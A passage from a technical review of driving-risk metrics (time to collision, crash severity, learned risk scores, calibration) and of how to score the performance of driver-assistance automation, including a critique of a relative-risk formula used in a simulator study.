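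On a sharper bend the ratio can fail completely. Suppose a car in the middle of its lane, with 0.85 m to spare on each side, enters a bend with a radius of 300 m at 25 m/s. Its sideways speed is zero at the start of the bend, so the ratio is infinite, but the car will cross the line in 0.9 s if the wheels stay straight. For such cases, Li and colleagues measure the car's position relative to the curved centreline and predict its path from the current steering angle. This still gives only the time until the car reaches a line or road edge, and the danger depends on whether a verge or an oncoming lorry is on the other side.

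### Adding severity

None of these measures accounts for how severe a crash would be. In the close-following case, the driver who reacts a second late hits the lead car at a relative speed of only 8 m/s, because both cars have been braking. In the fast-approach case, a driver who does nothing hits it at 15 m/s.

The usual measure of severity is delta-v, the change in a vehicle's speed during the collision. If the two vehicles move together after the impact, each one's delta-v is the relative speed multiplied by the other's share of their combined mass. For cars of equal mass it is half the relative speed. Westhofen and colleagues cite a model by Joksch for collisions between two vehicles:

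probability of a death ≈ (delta-v / 31.74 m/s)⁴

Without braking, delta-v is 2.5 m/s in the gentle approach and 7.5 m/s in the fast one. Under the model, the corresponding chances of a death are about 0.004% and 0.3%. Tripling the relative speed makes a death 81 times as likely, so severity can matter more than a difference of a second or two in TTC.

The fourth-power model does not apply to pedestrians, but delta-v still helps explain why severity depends on who is hit. When a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 15 m/s, the car's speed changes by 0.7 m/s and the pedestrian's by 14.3 m/s. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore bases its severity score on the type of road user and four levels of impact speed. The leader-follower experiment used a cruder scale that deducted twice as many points for hitting a pedestrian as for hitting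 a vehicle, regardless of speed.

An analyst then has to combine severity with the likelihood of a crash. The pedestrian risk index, another measure in the review by Westhofen and colleagues, multiplies the square of the predicted impact speed by the number of seconds by which the car would fail to stop in time, and sums the result over the encounter. Such products can rank moments by risk, but they are not expected losses. Halving a TTC of 2 s, for example, does not double the chance of a crash. Converting TTC into a probability requires data on how often such moments end in a crash.

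The components of risk are also worth recording separately. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) proposes tracking exposure (how many road users are at risk), imminence, potential severity and persistence, partly because each calls for a different response. With separate records, evaluators can check whether a verdict about reliance depends on one arbitrary weight, such as the two-to-one ratio between pedestrians and vehicles.

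### Several hazards at once

A driver may face a braking car ahead, a pedestrian at the kerb and a gust of wind in the same second. The simplest rule for estimating the overall risk is to use the worst hazard. Bang and colleagues give priority to the pair of road users with the lowest value, and Westhofen and colleagues suggest taking the maximum risk when the concern is one particular vehicle.

Averaging time to collision (TTC) across vehicles is a bad way to estimate momentary risk because it can hide a dangerous interaction. *V2V Spatiotemporal Interactive Pattern Recognition and Risk Analysis in Lane Changes* (2021) represents a lane change by the mean TTC of three interactions. If those TTCs are 1.5, 10 and 10 s, the mean is 7.2 s, which looks safe even though one TTC is only 1.5 s. A single infinite TTC would also make the mean infinite.

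Another rule works for risks expressed on a scale from 0 to 1. Two risks R₁ and R₂ combine as:

combined risk = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)

If R₁ is 0.5 and R₂ is 0.2, the combined risk is 0.6. When the risks are probabilities of independent events, this is the chance that at least one happens, so the rule suits unrelated hazards such as a pedestrian and a gust of wind. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* instead uses the rule to combine two scores for the same object, time-to-brake and brake threat number. Both scores come from the same gap and speeds, so the rule partly counts the same danger twice.

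No rule of this kind accounts for cases where responding to one hazard increases the risk from another. For example, braking hard for a pedestrian is a good response unless a lorry is close behind. Accounting for such cases requires simulating the response against all the hazards together.

### Time steps and smoothing

Risk can change greatly within a second. In the fast approach the gap shrinks by 15 m per second, so a log with one-second steps might contain only one or two readings before the crash. *AgentDrive* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026), a collection of simulated driving scenarios written by language models, uses steps of 0.1 s, which is also a sensible choice for judging reliance. *Analysis of risk levels for traffic on a multi-lane highway* (2017) uses one-second steps and averages over 30 or 60 s, which is reasonable for describing traffic flow but would hide a brief hazard.

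Sensor noise matters most when the speed difference is small. At a gap of 25 m, an error of 0.5 m/s in the speed difference changes a TTC of 5 s to between 4.5 and 5.6 s. If the true difference is only 0.5 m/s, the same error can give a TTC anywhere from 25 s to infinity. *hia-gat* (2026), a study of freeway conflicts, therefore counts TTC only when the gap is closing by more than half a foot (15 cm) per second. Analysts can also use 1/TTC, which falls smoothly to zero as TTC goes to infinity.

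Smoothing the positions and speeds before computing TTC is better than smoothing TTC afterwards. Salah and colleagues describe two common tools. A Kalman filter predicts each road user's next position and corrects the prediction with the new measurement. A Savitzky-Golay filter fits a curve through neighbouring readings to remove false peaks in speed and acceleration. Salah and colleagues warn that a real-time system cannot use future readings without adding a delay.

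An analyst working from a finished log should not use later readings to estimate the risk before a decision. Suppose a driver takes over and brakes hard at 10.0 s. A filter that averages half a second in each direction will include some of the braking in the speed it gives for 9.8 s, so that moment will look safer than it was because of the decision being examined.

### Choosing a threshold

To count risky moments, an analyst must choose a TTC threshold, and published thresholds vary widely. Ferrag and colleagues call a simulated drive unsafe if TTC drops below 0.5 s and a near miss if it drops below 1.0 s. They also specify minimum TTCs of 4.0, 2.5 and 1.5 s for easy, medium and hard scenarios. Salah and colleagues give 1.5 s as a common choice. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) counts every frame below 3 s as critical, and Gamerdinger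 and colleagues use 3 s in one of their labelling methods.

The choice can reverse a conclusion about reliance. Suppose a drive contains six hazards, with minimum TTCs of 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5 s. The driver steers by hand through the three with the lowest TTCs and leaves the automation on for the other three.

| TTC threshold | Hazards that count | With the automation on |
|---|---|---|
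| 0.5 s | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 s | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 s | 3 | 0 |
| 2.0 s | 4 | 1 |
| 3.0 s | 5 | 2 |
| 4.0 s | 6 | 3 |

The driver never uses the automation in risky moments when the threshold is 1.5 s, but uses it in half of the risky moments when the threshold is 4.0 s.

Thresholds vary partly because they serve different purposes. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) limits automatic braking to TTCs below a value such as 2 s, because the earlier the brakes engage, the more likely it is that the situation would have resolved itself. One scheme in the 2021 study of automatic braking at intersections requests 3 m/s² of braking at 2.0 s, 6 m/s² at 1.6 s and 10 m/s² at 0.7 s. These values suit a machine that can brake almost immediately. A driver has to notice the hazard, decide to take over and act, so a threshold for judging reliance should be higher.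 Westhofen and colleagues also note that suitable limits can differ between human and automated driving.

Statistics can make the choice of threshold less arbitrary. *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (2025) recommends extreme value theory, which models the rarest and most severe readings and helps determine where they begin. But a statistically extreme value is not necessarily the point at which a driver should have taken over. The safest practice is to repeat the analysis with several thresholds and report whether the conclusion changes.

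A threshold on the lowest TTC also doesn't account for how long the danger lasted. If TTC stays at 2.5 s for six seconds in one hazard and drops to 1 s for half a second in another, the second has the lower minimum, but the first gave the driver far longer to respond. Time-integrated TTC adds up how far TTC is below the threshold at each moment. With a threshold of 3 s, it is 0.5 × 6, or 3, for the long hazard and 2 × 0.5, or 1, for the short one.

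### Risk depends on who is driving

Westhofen and colleagues define criticality as the combined risk to everyone involved "when the traffic situation is continued". This definition is natural for a warning system, but using it to choose between two controllers is circular, because the gap and the speeds already reflect what the current controller has been doing.

Suppose a lead car brakes in the same way ten times, so the road is equally dangerous each time. The automation is on for five of these events and brakes early, so TTC never falls below 4 s. The driver is in control for the other five and brakes late, so TTC falls to 2 s. With a threshold of 3 s, the analyst finds five risky moments, all with the automation off, and may wrongly conclude that the driver sensibly avoids using the automation when the road is dangerous. The driver would have done better to leave it on.

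Poor automation produces the opposite error. The low-reliability assistant in the leader-follower experiment strayed from the correct following distance, so it could create short gaps even when the lead vehicle was driving steadily. Drivers who left it on would then appear to rely on automation in difficult conditions.

One solution is to measure risk before the choice takes effect, for example when the lead car's brake lights come on or the pedestrian first moves. The gap at that moment still depends on whether the driver or the automation was in control beforehand, but this does not matter for judging the choice, because both would have to start from that gap. Letting the automation follow so closely was a separate, earlier choice.

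The other solution is to compute the risk for both options. Li and colleagues' framework allows this because the analyst can replace the assumption of constant speed with a model of a particular controller, such as adaptive cruise control. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, 30 m apart, when the one in front brakes at 8 m/s². The automation reacts in 0.3 s but can brake at only 4 m/s². The driver can brake at 8 m/s², but only after a delay that depends on whether they are watching the road.

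| Who responds | Delay | Braking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver | 1 s | 8 m/s² | Stops 5 m short |
| Automation | 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | Hits the leader at 11.5 m/s |
| Inattentive driver | 2 s | 8 m/s² | Hits the leader at 16 m/s |

TTC is infinite for all three when the leader starts to brake, even though manual driving is the better option if the driver is watching the road and the worse option otherwise. The accuracy of this comparison depends on the assumed delays and braking limits, which should come from measurements of the actual system and driver.

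Computing risk this way also mixes risk with performance, which the method otherwise keeps separate. The automation's 11.5 m/s impact speed already reflects its weak brakes, so adding a penalty for poor braking would count the same fault twice. To score risk and performance separately, an analyst can instead compute risk at every moment using one reference response, such as a one-second delay followed by braking at 6 m/s², regardless of who is driving. Risk then depends only on the situation, and the performance scores can capture how much better or worse each controller is than the reference.

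## Learning risk from driving data and testing it against crashes

How dangerous a given TTC is depends on the situation. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* that a TTC of 3 s may be dangerous between two cars speeding along a motorway, but not between two drivers who are cooperating in a lane change or slowing down for an urban junction. TTC also doesn't give the probability of a crash.

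*Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) proposes replacing TTC with the smallest constant relative acceleration, in any direction, that would prevent the collision. This improves the physics, but like TTC, it doesn't show how often people in that situation crash. To find out, researchers use recorded driving to simulate what might happen next, to learn what spacing is normal, or to learn which of two moments is more dangerous.

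### Simulating many possible futures

To estimate the chance of a crash, de Gelder, Adjenughwure and colleagues (2023), in *PRISMA*, simulate the next few seconds many times and count the crashes. Their main example is a car following another on a motorway, and the method has four steps:

1. Describe the present moment with a few numbers: the speeds of both cars, the leader's acceleration and the gap.
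2. Learn from recorded traffic how the leader's speed might change over the next five seconds. The data were 469,453 moments from 18,182 interactions on US motorways.
3. Draw many possible futures for the leader, simulate the follower's response to each, and divide the number of crashes by the number of simulations. The follower is a model driver with a random reaction time (0.92 s on average) and a random braking limit (9.7 m/s² on average).
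4. Do this in advance for 10,129 different starting moments, because the simulations are too slow to run in real time. The risk at a new moment is then an average of the stored results, with most weight on the most similar moments.

The result weights each possible future by its likelihood. For example, the leader might keep a steady speed in 90% of futures and brake hard in the other 10%. If 1% of the steady-speed futures and 40% of the hard-braking futures end in a crash, the risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 4.9%.

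In one of the paper's examples, a car travelling at 25 m/s is 20 m behind another travelling at a steady 12 m/s. TTC is 1.5 s, and the estimated chance of a crash is about 14%. That estimate depends heavily on the model. An older formula by Wang and Stamatiadis uses the same reaction times and braking limits, but assumes that the leader keeps its speed and that the follower brakes as hard as possible after reacting. Under those assumptions, the following driver has to react within about 0.9 s to avoid a crash. Roughly half of the assumed reaction times are longer, so the estimated chance of a crash is about 50%.

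The number of simulations also limits the accuracy. When *N* simulations give an estimated probability *p*, the variance of the estimate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. In the motorway example, de Gelder and colleagues ran at least ten simulations per starting moment and continued until the variance was below 0.1. Ten simulations always meet that condition, because *p*(1 − *p*) never exceeds 0.25. With only ten, a true risk of 14% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Averaging over similar moments reduces the error, but an analyst who needs the probability itself needs far more simulations, about 1,200 to cut the standard error to one point.

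An analyst can also replace the model driver with a model of the automation, or count events other than crashes, such as TTC falling below 1 s within the next five seconds. The simulations include only detected road users, so they omit a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. To account for such hazards, the analyst needs a separate method, such as the learned map of hidden hazards in *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*.

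Nobody knows the true risk of a single moment, so De Gelder and colleagues could not check the 14% against it. They instead tested whether their estimate moved in the right direction. It should rise with the closing speed, the follower's speed and the reaction time, and fall with a larger gap or stronger brakes. Across 100,000 combinations of these variables, it mostly did. But a measure that doubled every small risk could also pass this test.

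### Learning what spacing is normal

In *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Jiao, Calvert and colleagues train the generalised surrogate safety measure (GSSM) on everyday driving. It needs no crash records or model of how drivers respond. GSSM learns how much space road users normally leave in each context and treats unusually small spacing as risky. This assumes that drivers keep distances that feel safe to them, so they seldom choose to come much closer.

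The 2024 paper by Jiao and colleagues sets out the calculation for an earlier version:

1. Describe the context, including the speeds of both vehicles, their lengths and headings, and the direction of the other vehicle.
2. Predict the distribution of spacings in that context. The logarithm of the spacing follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, both of which depend on the context.
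3. Find the share *F* of normal spacings that are smaller than the present spacing *s*. The formula is *F* = Φ((ln *s* − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
4. Convert *F* into an intensity, *n* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *F*). This is the number of similar encounters needed for an even chance that at least one is closer than the present one.

Suppose two cars are 8 m apart and σ is 0.5. In fast traffic with a median spacing of 20 m, only 3.3% of spacings are smaller, and the intensity is 20. In slow traffic with a median of 10 m, 33% are smaller, and the intensity is 1.7. The best warning threshold in the 2024 study was an intensity of 17, which corresponds to the closest 4% of spacings. A spacing of 8 m would therefore trigger a warning only in the fast traffic.

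Jiao and colleagues evaluated the 2026 version on 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes. They measured precision, the share of warnings that precede real danger, and recall, the share of dangerous events that trigger a warning. A basic version that used only motion at a single instant had an average precision of 0.9 across all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect. It gave a median of 2.6 s to prevent the collision. Adding information about the interaction and its context improved the results.

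### Unusual is not the same as dangerous

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, object to all measures that treat rare situations as risky. They expect such measures to produce both false alarms and missed hazards. For example, a lorry that inches past a parked car with 30 cm to spare gets a high risk score because it is unusually close, even though it can stop almost at once. If most drivers on a busy motorway follow 0.4 s behind the car in front, that spacing gets a low score because it is normal there, despite the danger.

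In the 2024 study, TTC and the spacing measure together flagged 750 conflicts among 13,364 lane changes on German motorways. Both measures flagged 67 of these, TTC alone flagged 18, and the spacing measure alone flagged 665. Many of the 665 may be real dangers that TTC missed because the cars were side by side. Others may have been flagged only because the cars' positions were uncommon. The study did not compare these lane changes with crash records, so it can't show how many were dangerous.

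One way to limit the problem is to keep the learned score close to a physical formula. In *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026), Luo, Jiang and colleagues start from the time needed to respond to a hazard, which is the reaction time, plus the closing speed divided by the available braking, plus a margin for uncertainty. A neural network then adjusts this time to the context, but can at most halve or double its median. Because the score uses what the road users did afterwards, it is better suited to comparing finished drives than to judging single decisions.

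### Learning from comparisons

It is hard to say whether a moment carries a 2% or a 5% risk of a crash, but often easy to say which of two moments is more dangerous. Li, Zhong and colleagues therefore train a neural network on pairs of moments. The network gives each moment a score *R*, and the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, converts two scores into the probability that moment *i* is riskier than moment *j*:

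P(*i* riskier than *j*) = e^R(*i*) / (e^R(*i*) + e^R(*j*)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(*i*) − R(*j*)))

If the scores for moments *i* and *j* are 3 and 1, the probability that *i* is riskier is 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the known orderings as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct ordering. In this example, the penalty is 0.13 if *i* is riskier and 2.13 if *j* is, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training.

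The pairs come from three sources:

- **Time within an event.** In a sequence that ends in a crash or near-crash, a later moment counts as riskier than an earlier one.
- **Dangerous and ordinary sequences.** Any moment from a crash or near-crash sequence counts as riskier than any moment from uneventful driving.
- **Physics.** A moment becomes riskier if one changes a single variable in a dangerous direction, for example by shortening the gap, raising the closing speed or making a vehicle larger.

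These rules partly address the objection about unusual situations. Spacing that is rare but harmless no longer gets a high score just for being rare, and the physical comparisons teach the network that shorter gaps are worse even where short gaps are common. But the rules don't always hold, because danger can ease for a second in the middle of a conflict, and the first moments of a crash sequence may be no riskier than ordinary traffic. The method tolerates some wrong pairs because it learns from thousands. In one crash that the paper illustrates, the score dipped when the cars' relative speed briefly fell, so the network had learned more than to raise the score as impact approached.

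The physical comparisons alone were not enough. A network trained only on them levelled off at about 0.61 on a scale where 1 means no false alarms at high recall. Comparisons within events reached 0.91, and comparisons between dangerous and ordinary sequences reached 0.90. Simulated traffic alone gave only about 0.20, though it helped when real events were scarce.

### What counts as a successful warning

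Most of the evidence for these measures comes from naturalistic driving studies, in which researchers fit people's cars with instruments and record their everyday driving. The 100-Car study covered about 2 million miles (3.2 million km) in the United States in the early 2000s. SHRP2 is a later, much larger American study. The 100-Car event database lists 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes, but Jiao and colleagues could reconstruct the vehicles' movements for only 180 events, 11 of them crashes. Tests on these data therefore rely mostly on near-crashes.

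Li, Zhong and colleagues compared their score with GSSM, with a two-dimensional version of TTC and with two other formulas. They trained and tested the network on separate parts of the 100-Car data, then trained it on all of the 100-Car data and tested it on SHRP2 crashes. A measure gives a warning when it first crosses a threshold. The warning is a hit if it comes before the impact in a crash or before the most critical moment in a near-crash. An event with no warning by then is a miss, and any warning during an uneventful sequence is a false alarm.

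In the table, precision is a measure's highest precision when it detects at least 90% of dangerous events (a recall of at least 90%). The false-alarm rate is the average share of uneventful sequences that trigger a warning as recall rises from 90% to 100%. Lead time is the longest average warning time with a precision of at least 90%.

| Data | Measure | Precision | False-alarm rate | Lead time |
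|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-Car | TTC | 65.4% | 19.9% | 3.3 s |
| 100-Car | GSSM | 97.2% | 17.2% | 3.5 s |
| 100-Car | Comparisons | 99.4% | 2.9% | 4.3 s |
| SHRP2 | TTC | 0% | 48.0% | 1.8 s |
| SHRP2 | GSSM | 93.7% | 23.5% | 2.6 s |
| SHRP2 | Comparisons | 93.7% | 14.2% | 6.0 s |

The comparison method did best on the 100-Car data. On SHRP2, its precision only equalled GSSM's, but it produced fewer false alarms at the highest levels of recall and warned much earlier. TTC's 0% on SHRP2 probably means that no TTC threshold caught 90% of the crashes, because TTC stays infinite in some of them. It can't mean that all of TTC's warnings were false, since TTC has a lead time at 90% precision.

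TTC did far better in the 2024 study, which used 66 near-crashes from the same 100-Car data. With a threshold of 4.2 s, it detected 62 of them with no false alarms, while the spacing measure detected 63 with three false alarms. But 64 of those near-crashes involved a vehicle directly ahead or behind, where TTC works best, and the study excluded events with hard braking in the first three seconds. TTC may therefore be good enough for a study of car-following on a straight road, but the case for a learned measure is stronger where cars merge, turn or cross.

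It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the comparisons themselves. When Li, Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned GSSM with comparisons, its false-alarm rate on the 100-Car data fell only from 17.2% to 16.8%. A new network with the same inputs reached 2.9%, so GSSM is probably limited by judging only spacing. However, the fine-tuning used only pairs from within the same event, while the new network was trained on all three sources.

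The lead times also need careful interpretation, because the studies count them differently. Li, Zhong and colleagues count from the first time the score crosses the threshold, so a brief crossing six seconds before a crash counts as six seconds of lead time, even if the score then drops again. In the 2024 study, Jiao and colleagues avoid this by counting from the last change from safe to unsafe. They also point out that an earlier warning isn't always better for a driver, who typically needs 1 to 1.3 s to start braking and may find very early warnings distracting.

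Precision would be much lower in everyday traffic. The 100-Car test had 180 dangerous sequences and 129 uneventful ones. With that mix, a measure that catches 90% of the dangerous sequences and gives false alarms in 1% of the others has a precision of 99%. If only one sequence in 1,000 is dangerous, the same measure has a precision of 8%. The uneventful 100-Car sequences were also unusually calm, because the selection excluded any braking harder than 1.5 m/s². If an analyst uses such a measure to search a whole drive for risky moments, many of the moments it flags will probably be harmless.

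### Ranking moments and estimating probabilities

All the tests above measure how well a score separates dangerous moments from safe ones, not whether a score of 0.1 means a 10% chance of a crash. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change its result. Li, Zhong and colleagues fix the top of the scale by training the network to give moments of impact a set value, but a score halfway up the scale doesn't mean a 50% chance of a crash.

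A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a crash probability either. Jiao and colleagues state that the "conflict probability" in their 2024 paper is not the probability of a collision. At an intensity of 1, it equals 1 − *F*, which is 50% for two cars an ordinary, median distance apart.

Ranking moments by risk is enough to find the ten most dangerous moments of a drive and check whether the automation was on, but weighing the danger against the benefit of automation requires a probability. In the leader-follower experiment, the penalty was 100 points for hitting a pedestrian and 2 for leaving the lane. If a driver taking over now would certainly leave the lane and the assistant would not, keeping the assistant on is better only if it raises the chance of hitting a pedestrian by less than 2 percentage points. A ranking is not enough to decide this, because the riskiest moment of a quiet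 drive may carry a risk of only 0.1%.

### Checking probabilities against outcomes

Risk estimates are calibrated if about 10% of the moments with an estimated risk of 10% end in a crash, and likewise for every other value. (This is calibration of the estimates, not of the driver's trust.) To check it, an analyst sorts the moments into bins by predicted risk and compares the predicted number of crashes in each bin with the number that happened. Here is an invented example with 10,000 separate hazards in a simulator:

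| Predicted risk | Hazards | Mean prediction | Crashes predicted | Crashes observed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 8,000 | 0.5% | 40 | 18 | 0.2% |
| 1–10% | 1,500 | 4% | 60 | 31 | 2.1% |
| 10–50% | 400 | 25% | 100 | 48 | 12% |
| Over 50% | 100 | 70% | 70 | 36 | 36% |

The bins are in the right order, but the predictions are about twice as high as they should be. With the 2-point limit from the pedestrian example, an analyst who accepted a predicted increase of 3 points would judge it a mistake to leave the assistant on, although the true increase was about 1.5 points. The analyst can use the observed rates as corrected probabilities after testing them on new data.

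On real roads, crashes are too rare for this to work well. De Gelder and colleagues cite a rate of about 1.3 crashes per million vehicle kilometres in the United States in 2018. Estimating a single crash rate with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 crashes, or 77 million km of driving at the 2018 rate. That is 24 times the distance in the 100-Car study, and each bin needs its own crashes. Small bins provide little evidence. If 1,000 separate moments have a predicted risk of 0.1% and none ends in a crash, the result is consistent with the prediction, but a true risk of 0.3% would also produce no crashes about 5% of the time.

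Crash probability also depends on what counts as a crash. At 1.3 crashes per million km, the 100-Car drivers should have had about four crashes, but the database lists 68, presumably because the instruments recorded many minor bumps that never reach official statistics. A probability calibrated on one definition could be wrong by a factor of ten or more under the other.

Researchers can get more data by counting near-crashes, but the probability they calibrate is then that of a near-crash rather than a crash. Extreme value theory can extrapolate from near-crashes to crashes. De Gelder and colleagues warn that it needs a lot of data, may carry over the assumptions of the measure it starts from, and does not account for changes in driver behavior. The last limitation is serious when automation takes over from a person. Most dangerous moments in the 100-Car data ended safely because someone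 braked or steered, so a probability calibrated on those drivers may not hold for a system that responds differently.

Without a calibrated probability, an analyst can still work out how large the added risk would have to be to change the verdict. In the pedestrian example, that threshold is 2 percentage points. If all plausible estimates are below 0.5 points, or all are above 10, the exact value doesn't affect the verdict. If they range from 1 to 5 points, the analyst can't tell from the data whether leaving the assistant on was a mistake.

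## Scoring the automation's performance

A risk estimate describes how dangerous a moment is, but not whether the automation or the driver would handle it better. To compare the two, an analyst needs a performance score for each, which is its losses in a given kind of situation divided by the amount of driving that produced them.

### What counts as poor performance

Lane and distance errors are easy to score because a log contains them at every time step. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures lane error as half the sum of the distances to the left and right lane lines. The two distances must have opposite signs, because with two positive distances the formula would always give half the width of the lane. If the left line is 1.95 m away and the right line 1.55 m away, the sum is −1.95 + 1.55 = −0.4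 m, so the car is 0.2 m off centre.

Average error can hide the errors that matter. A car that is always 0.2 m off centre has the same average error as one that is perfectly centred for four seconds out of five and a metre off for the fifth. In a 3.5 m lane, a car 1.85 m wide has 0.83 m to spare on each side, so the second car keeps crossing the line.

Counting failures avoids this problem but requires a threshold. Wang, Wang and colleagues call a lane error above 0.25 m an anomaly, and an error above 0.65 m or any disengagement a critical failure. Disengagements are a doubtful measure of failure, because drivers also switch the automation off for reasons unrelated to its performance. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) draws on 16,446 real takeovers by 364 drivers. It excludes those in which the driver wanted to turn, change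 lanes or stop at a red light, and some whose context was unclear, which leaves 6,206 (38%).

Penalty points put different errors on one scale, but a single rare event can dominate the total. In the leader-follower experiment, one collision with a pedestrian could determine the score for a whole drive. Unsafe moments, such as those with a time to collision (TTC) below 1.5 s, are more common than collisions, so counting them gives steadier scores, though the scores depend on the threshold. Keeping separate counts alongside the points lets an analyst check whether one collision accounts for the result.

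The score also depends on whose errors it includes. In the leader-follower experiment, failing to press the button for a pedestrian was always the driver's error, even with the assistant on, so it doesn't belong in a score of how well the assistant drives. A comparison of driving with and without the assistant, however, should count the combined losses of driver and assistant, including those from missed button presses, because switching on the assistant may free the driver to watch for pedestrians or may make the driver less alert.

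### Why the score depends on context

Production cars provide good evidence that automation performs differently in different contexts. *OpenLKA* (2025) is a dataset with 389.1 hours of driving in 62 car models with lane-keeping assist, which steers to keep the car in its lane. Wang, Wang and colleagues analysed recordings from it and found that cars stayed within 0.2 m of the lane's centre on nearly straight roads with clear markings. But in a sharp left bend, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 ran 1.2 m wide, possibly because safety limits on its steering kept it from turning quickly enough. On a pale road with white markings, a car strayed 0.4 m to the right and then 0.8 m to the left as a lorry passed on that side.

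Even an average for bends alone can hide such failures. Wang, Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line to lane error and curvature, and found that cars drifted further outward as bends became sharper. If curvature is in 1/m, as their other thresholds suggest, the slope of about −8.3 means that a bend with a radius of 200 m shifts the car by only about 4 cm. The Ioniq's 1.2 m deviation was a different kind of event, which an analyst looking only at the fitted line would miss.

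Sharp bends, faded markings and low contrast between markings and road were most strongly associated with failure, especially in combination, so they are sensible features for defining contexts. However, the dataset can't be used directly to estimate failure rates, because Wang, Wang and colleagues designed the sample to include about as much normal driving as failures, regardless of how often the system fails on the road.

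An invented 60-minute trip shows what an average over the whole trip would hide. The scores are penalty points per minute.

| Context | Minutes | Automation | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straights | 50 | 1 | 3 |
| Bends | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Whole trip | 60 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

On average, the automation does better than driving by hand. A driver who left it on throughout would lose 130 points, compared with 190 for one who drove by hand throughout. Using it on the straights and taking over for the bends would reduce the loss to 90.

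If this driver lost 12 points per minute in bends instead of 4, the automation would be the better option there too. Manual scores therefore have to come from the same contexts and, ideally, from the same driver.

Time spent outside the lane is a fairer basis for comparing the driver with the automation than distance from the lane's centre. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that skilled drivers steer slightly towards the inside of a bend, which leaves room for a later drift outward. A driver who deliberately passes 0.3 m inside the centre would count as an anomaly under the 0.25 m threshold, even though the driver is in full control.

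### Relative risk in the leader-follower experiment

*Performance and Relative Risk Dynamics during Driving Simulation Tasks* (2022) compares the two options in the leader-follower experiment with one number, calculated for each driver at every time *t*:

relative risk = points lost with automation on / (points lost with automation off + 1)

Both totals run from the start of the drive. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when the driver has lost no points while driving manually. The paper treats a value above 1 as a sign that the driver is more likely to lose points with the automation and that manual control is the rational choice.

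For roughly the first 250 seconds, average relative risk rose quickly with the low-reliability assistants, especially the full one, and more slowly with the high-reliability assistants. After that, the order reversed, and relative risk was higher with the high-reliability assistants. The paper concludes that drivers are willing to take more risk with more reliable automation and adapt to unreliable automation in ways that lower their risk.

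The two lowest-scoring drivers had a large spike in relative risk about 100 seconds into three of the four automated conditions. With the unreliable full assistant, their average exceeded the middle group's by 85. The paper interprets the spikes as a sign of poorly calibrated trust, because these drivers seemed to use the automation where it performed badly.

But the formula can produce such a spike from a single event. Suppose one of the two drivers hits a pedestrian with the automation on before losing any points while driving manually. That driver's relative risk jumps to 100/(0 + 1) = 100, which raises the pair's average by about 50. If the driver then takes over and leaves the lane twice, relative risk falls to 100/(4 + 1) = 20. The scores would then look like those of a driver learning from a mistake, even if the driver had learned nothing.

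### The missing exposure

A more basic flaw is that the formula ignores how long the automation was on. Suppose a driver loses 30 points in 10 minutes with the automation on and 12 points in 2 minutes of manual driving. The driver lost 3 points per minute with the automation and 6 per minute without it, so if the minutes were equally difficult, the automation was twice as good. Yet relative risk is 30/(12 + 1), or 2.3, which seems to favour manual control.

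This flaw could explain why relative risk was higher with the reliable assistants, because drivers also used those more. If a driver loses points at the same rate in both modes, the ratio of points lost equals the time with the automation on divided by the time with it off. The table shows this ratio for each assistant, calculated from the average share of time drivers had it on and ignoring the added 1.

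| Assistant | Share of time on | Ratio at equal loss rates |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, high reliability | 0.77 | 3.3 |
| Full, high reliability | 0.68 | 2.1 |
| Speed, low reliability | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Full, low reliability | 0.32 | 0.47 |

Exposure alone puts both reliable assistants above both unreliable ones in relative risk, as in the published results. The effect is large enough that a reliable assistant's loss rate, relative to manual driving, could be only a quarter of the unreliable version's and its relative risk would still be higher. The timing also fits this explanation. At the start of the drive, when drivers used all the assistants about equally, the unreliable ones had the higher relative risk, as expected. The order reversed after drivers had cut back on the unreliable ones.

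Unexpectedly, relative risk was higher with the reliable full assistant than with the reliable speed assistant, even though drivers used the full assistant less. They may have lost points faster with it, or a few extreme ratios may have raised the average. For example, a driver who loses 40 points with automation and none by hand has a relative risk of 40, while one who loses 10 with automation and 20 by hand has a relative risk of 0.48. Their average is about 20, which is far from both values.

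Exposure is therefore a likely explanation for the main pattern, but proving it would require each driver's points and minutes in each mode, not just the averages. Until someone publishes the individual data, the results don't support the conclusion that drivers take more risk with reliable automation, since they may just have used it for longer.

### Dividing by all tasks

In their 2023 review, Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues give a better definition. They first calculate a separate risk for each mode:

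risk with automation = failed tasks with automation on / all tasks with automation on

risk by hand = failed tasks with automation off / all tasks with automation off

Relative risk is the risk under automation divided by the risk under manual control. A value below 1 means the automation is safer, and a value above 1 means manual control is.

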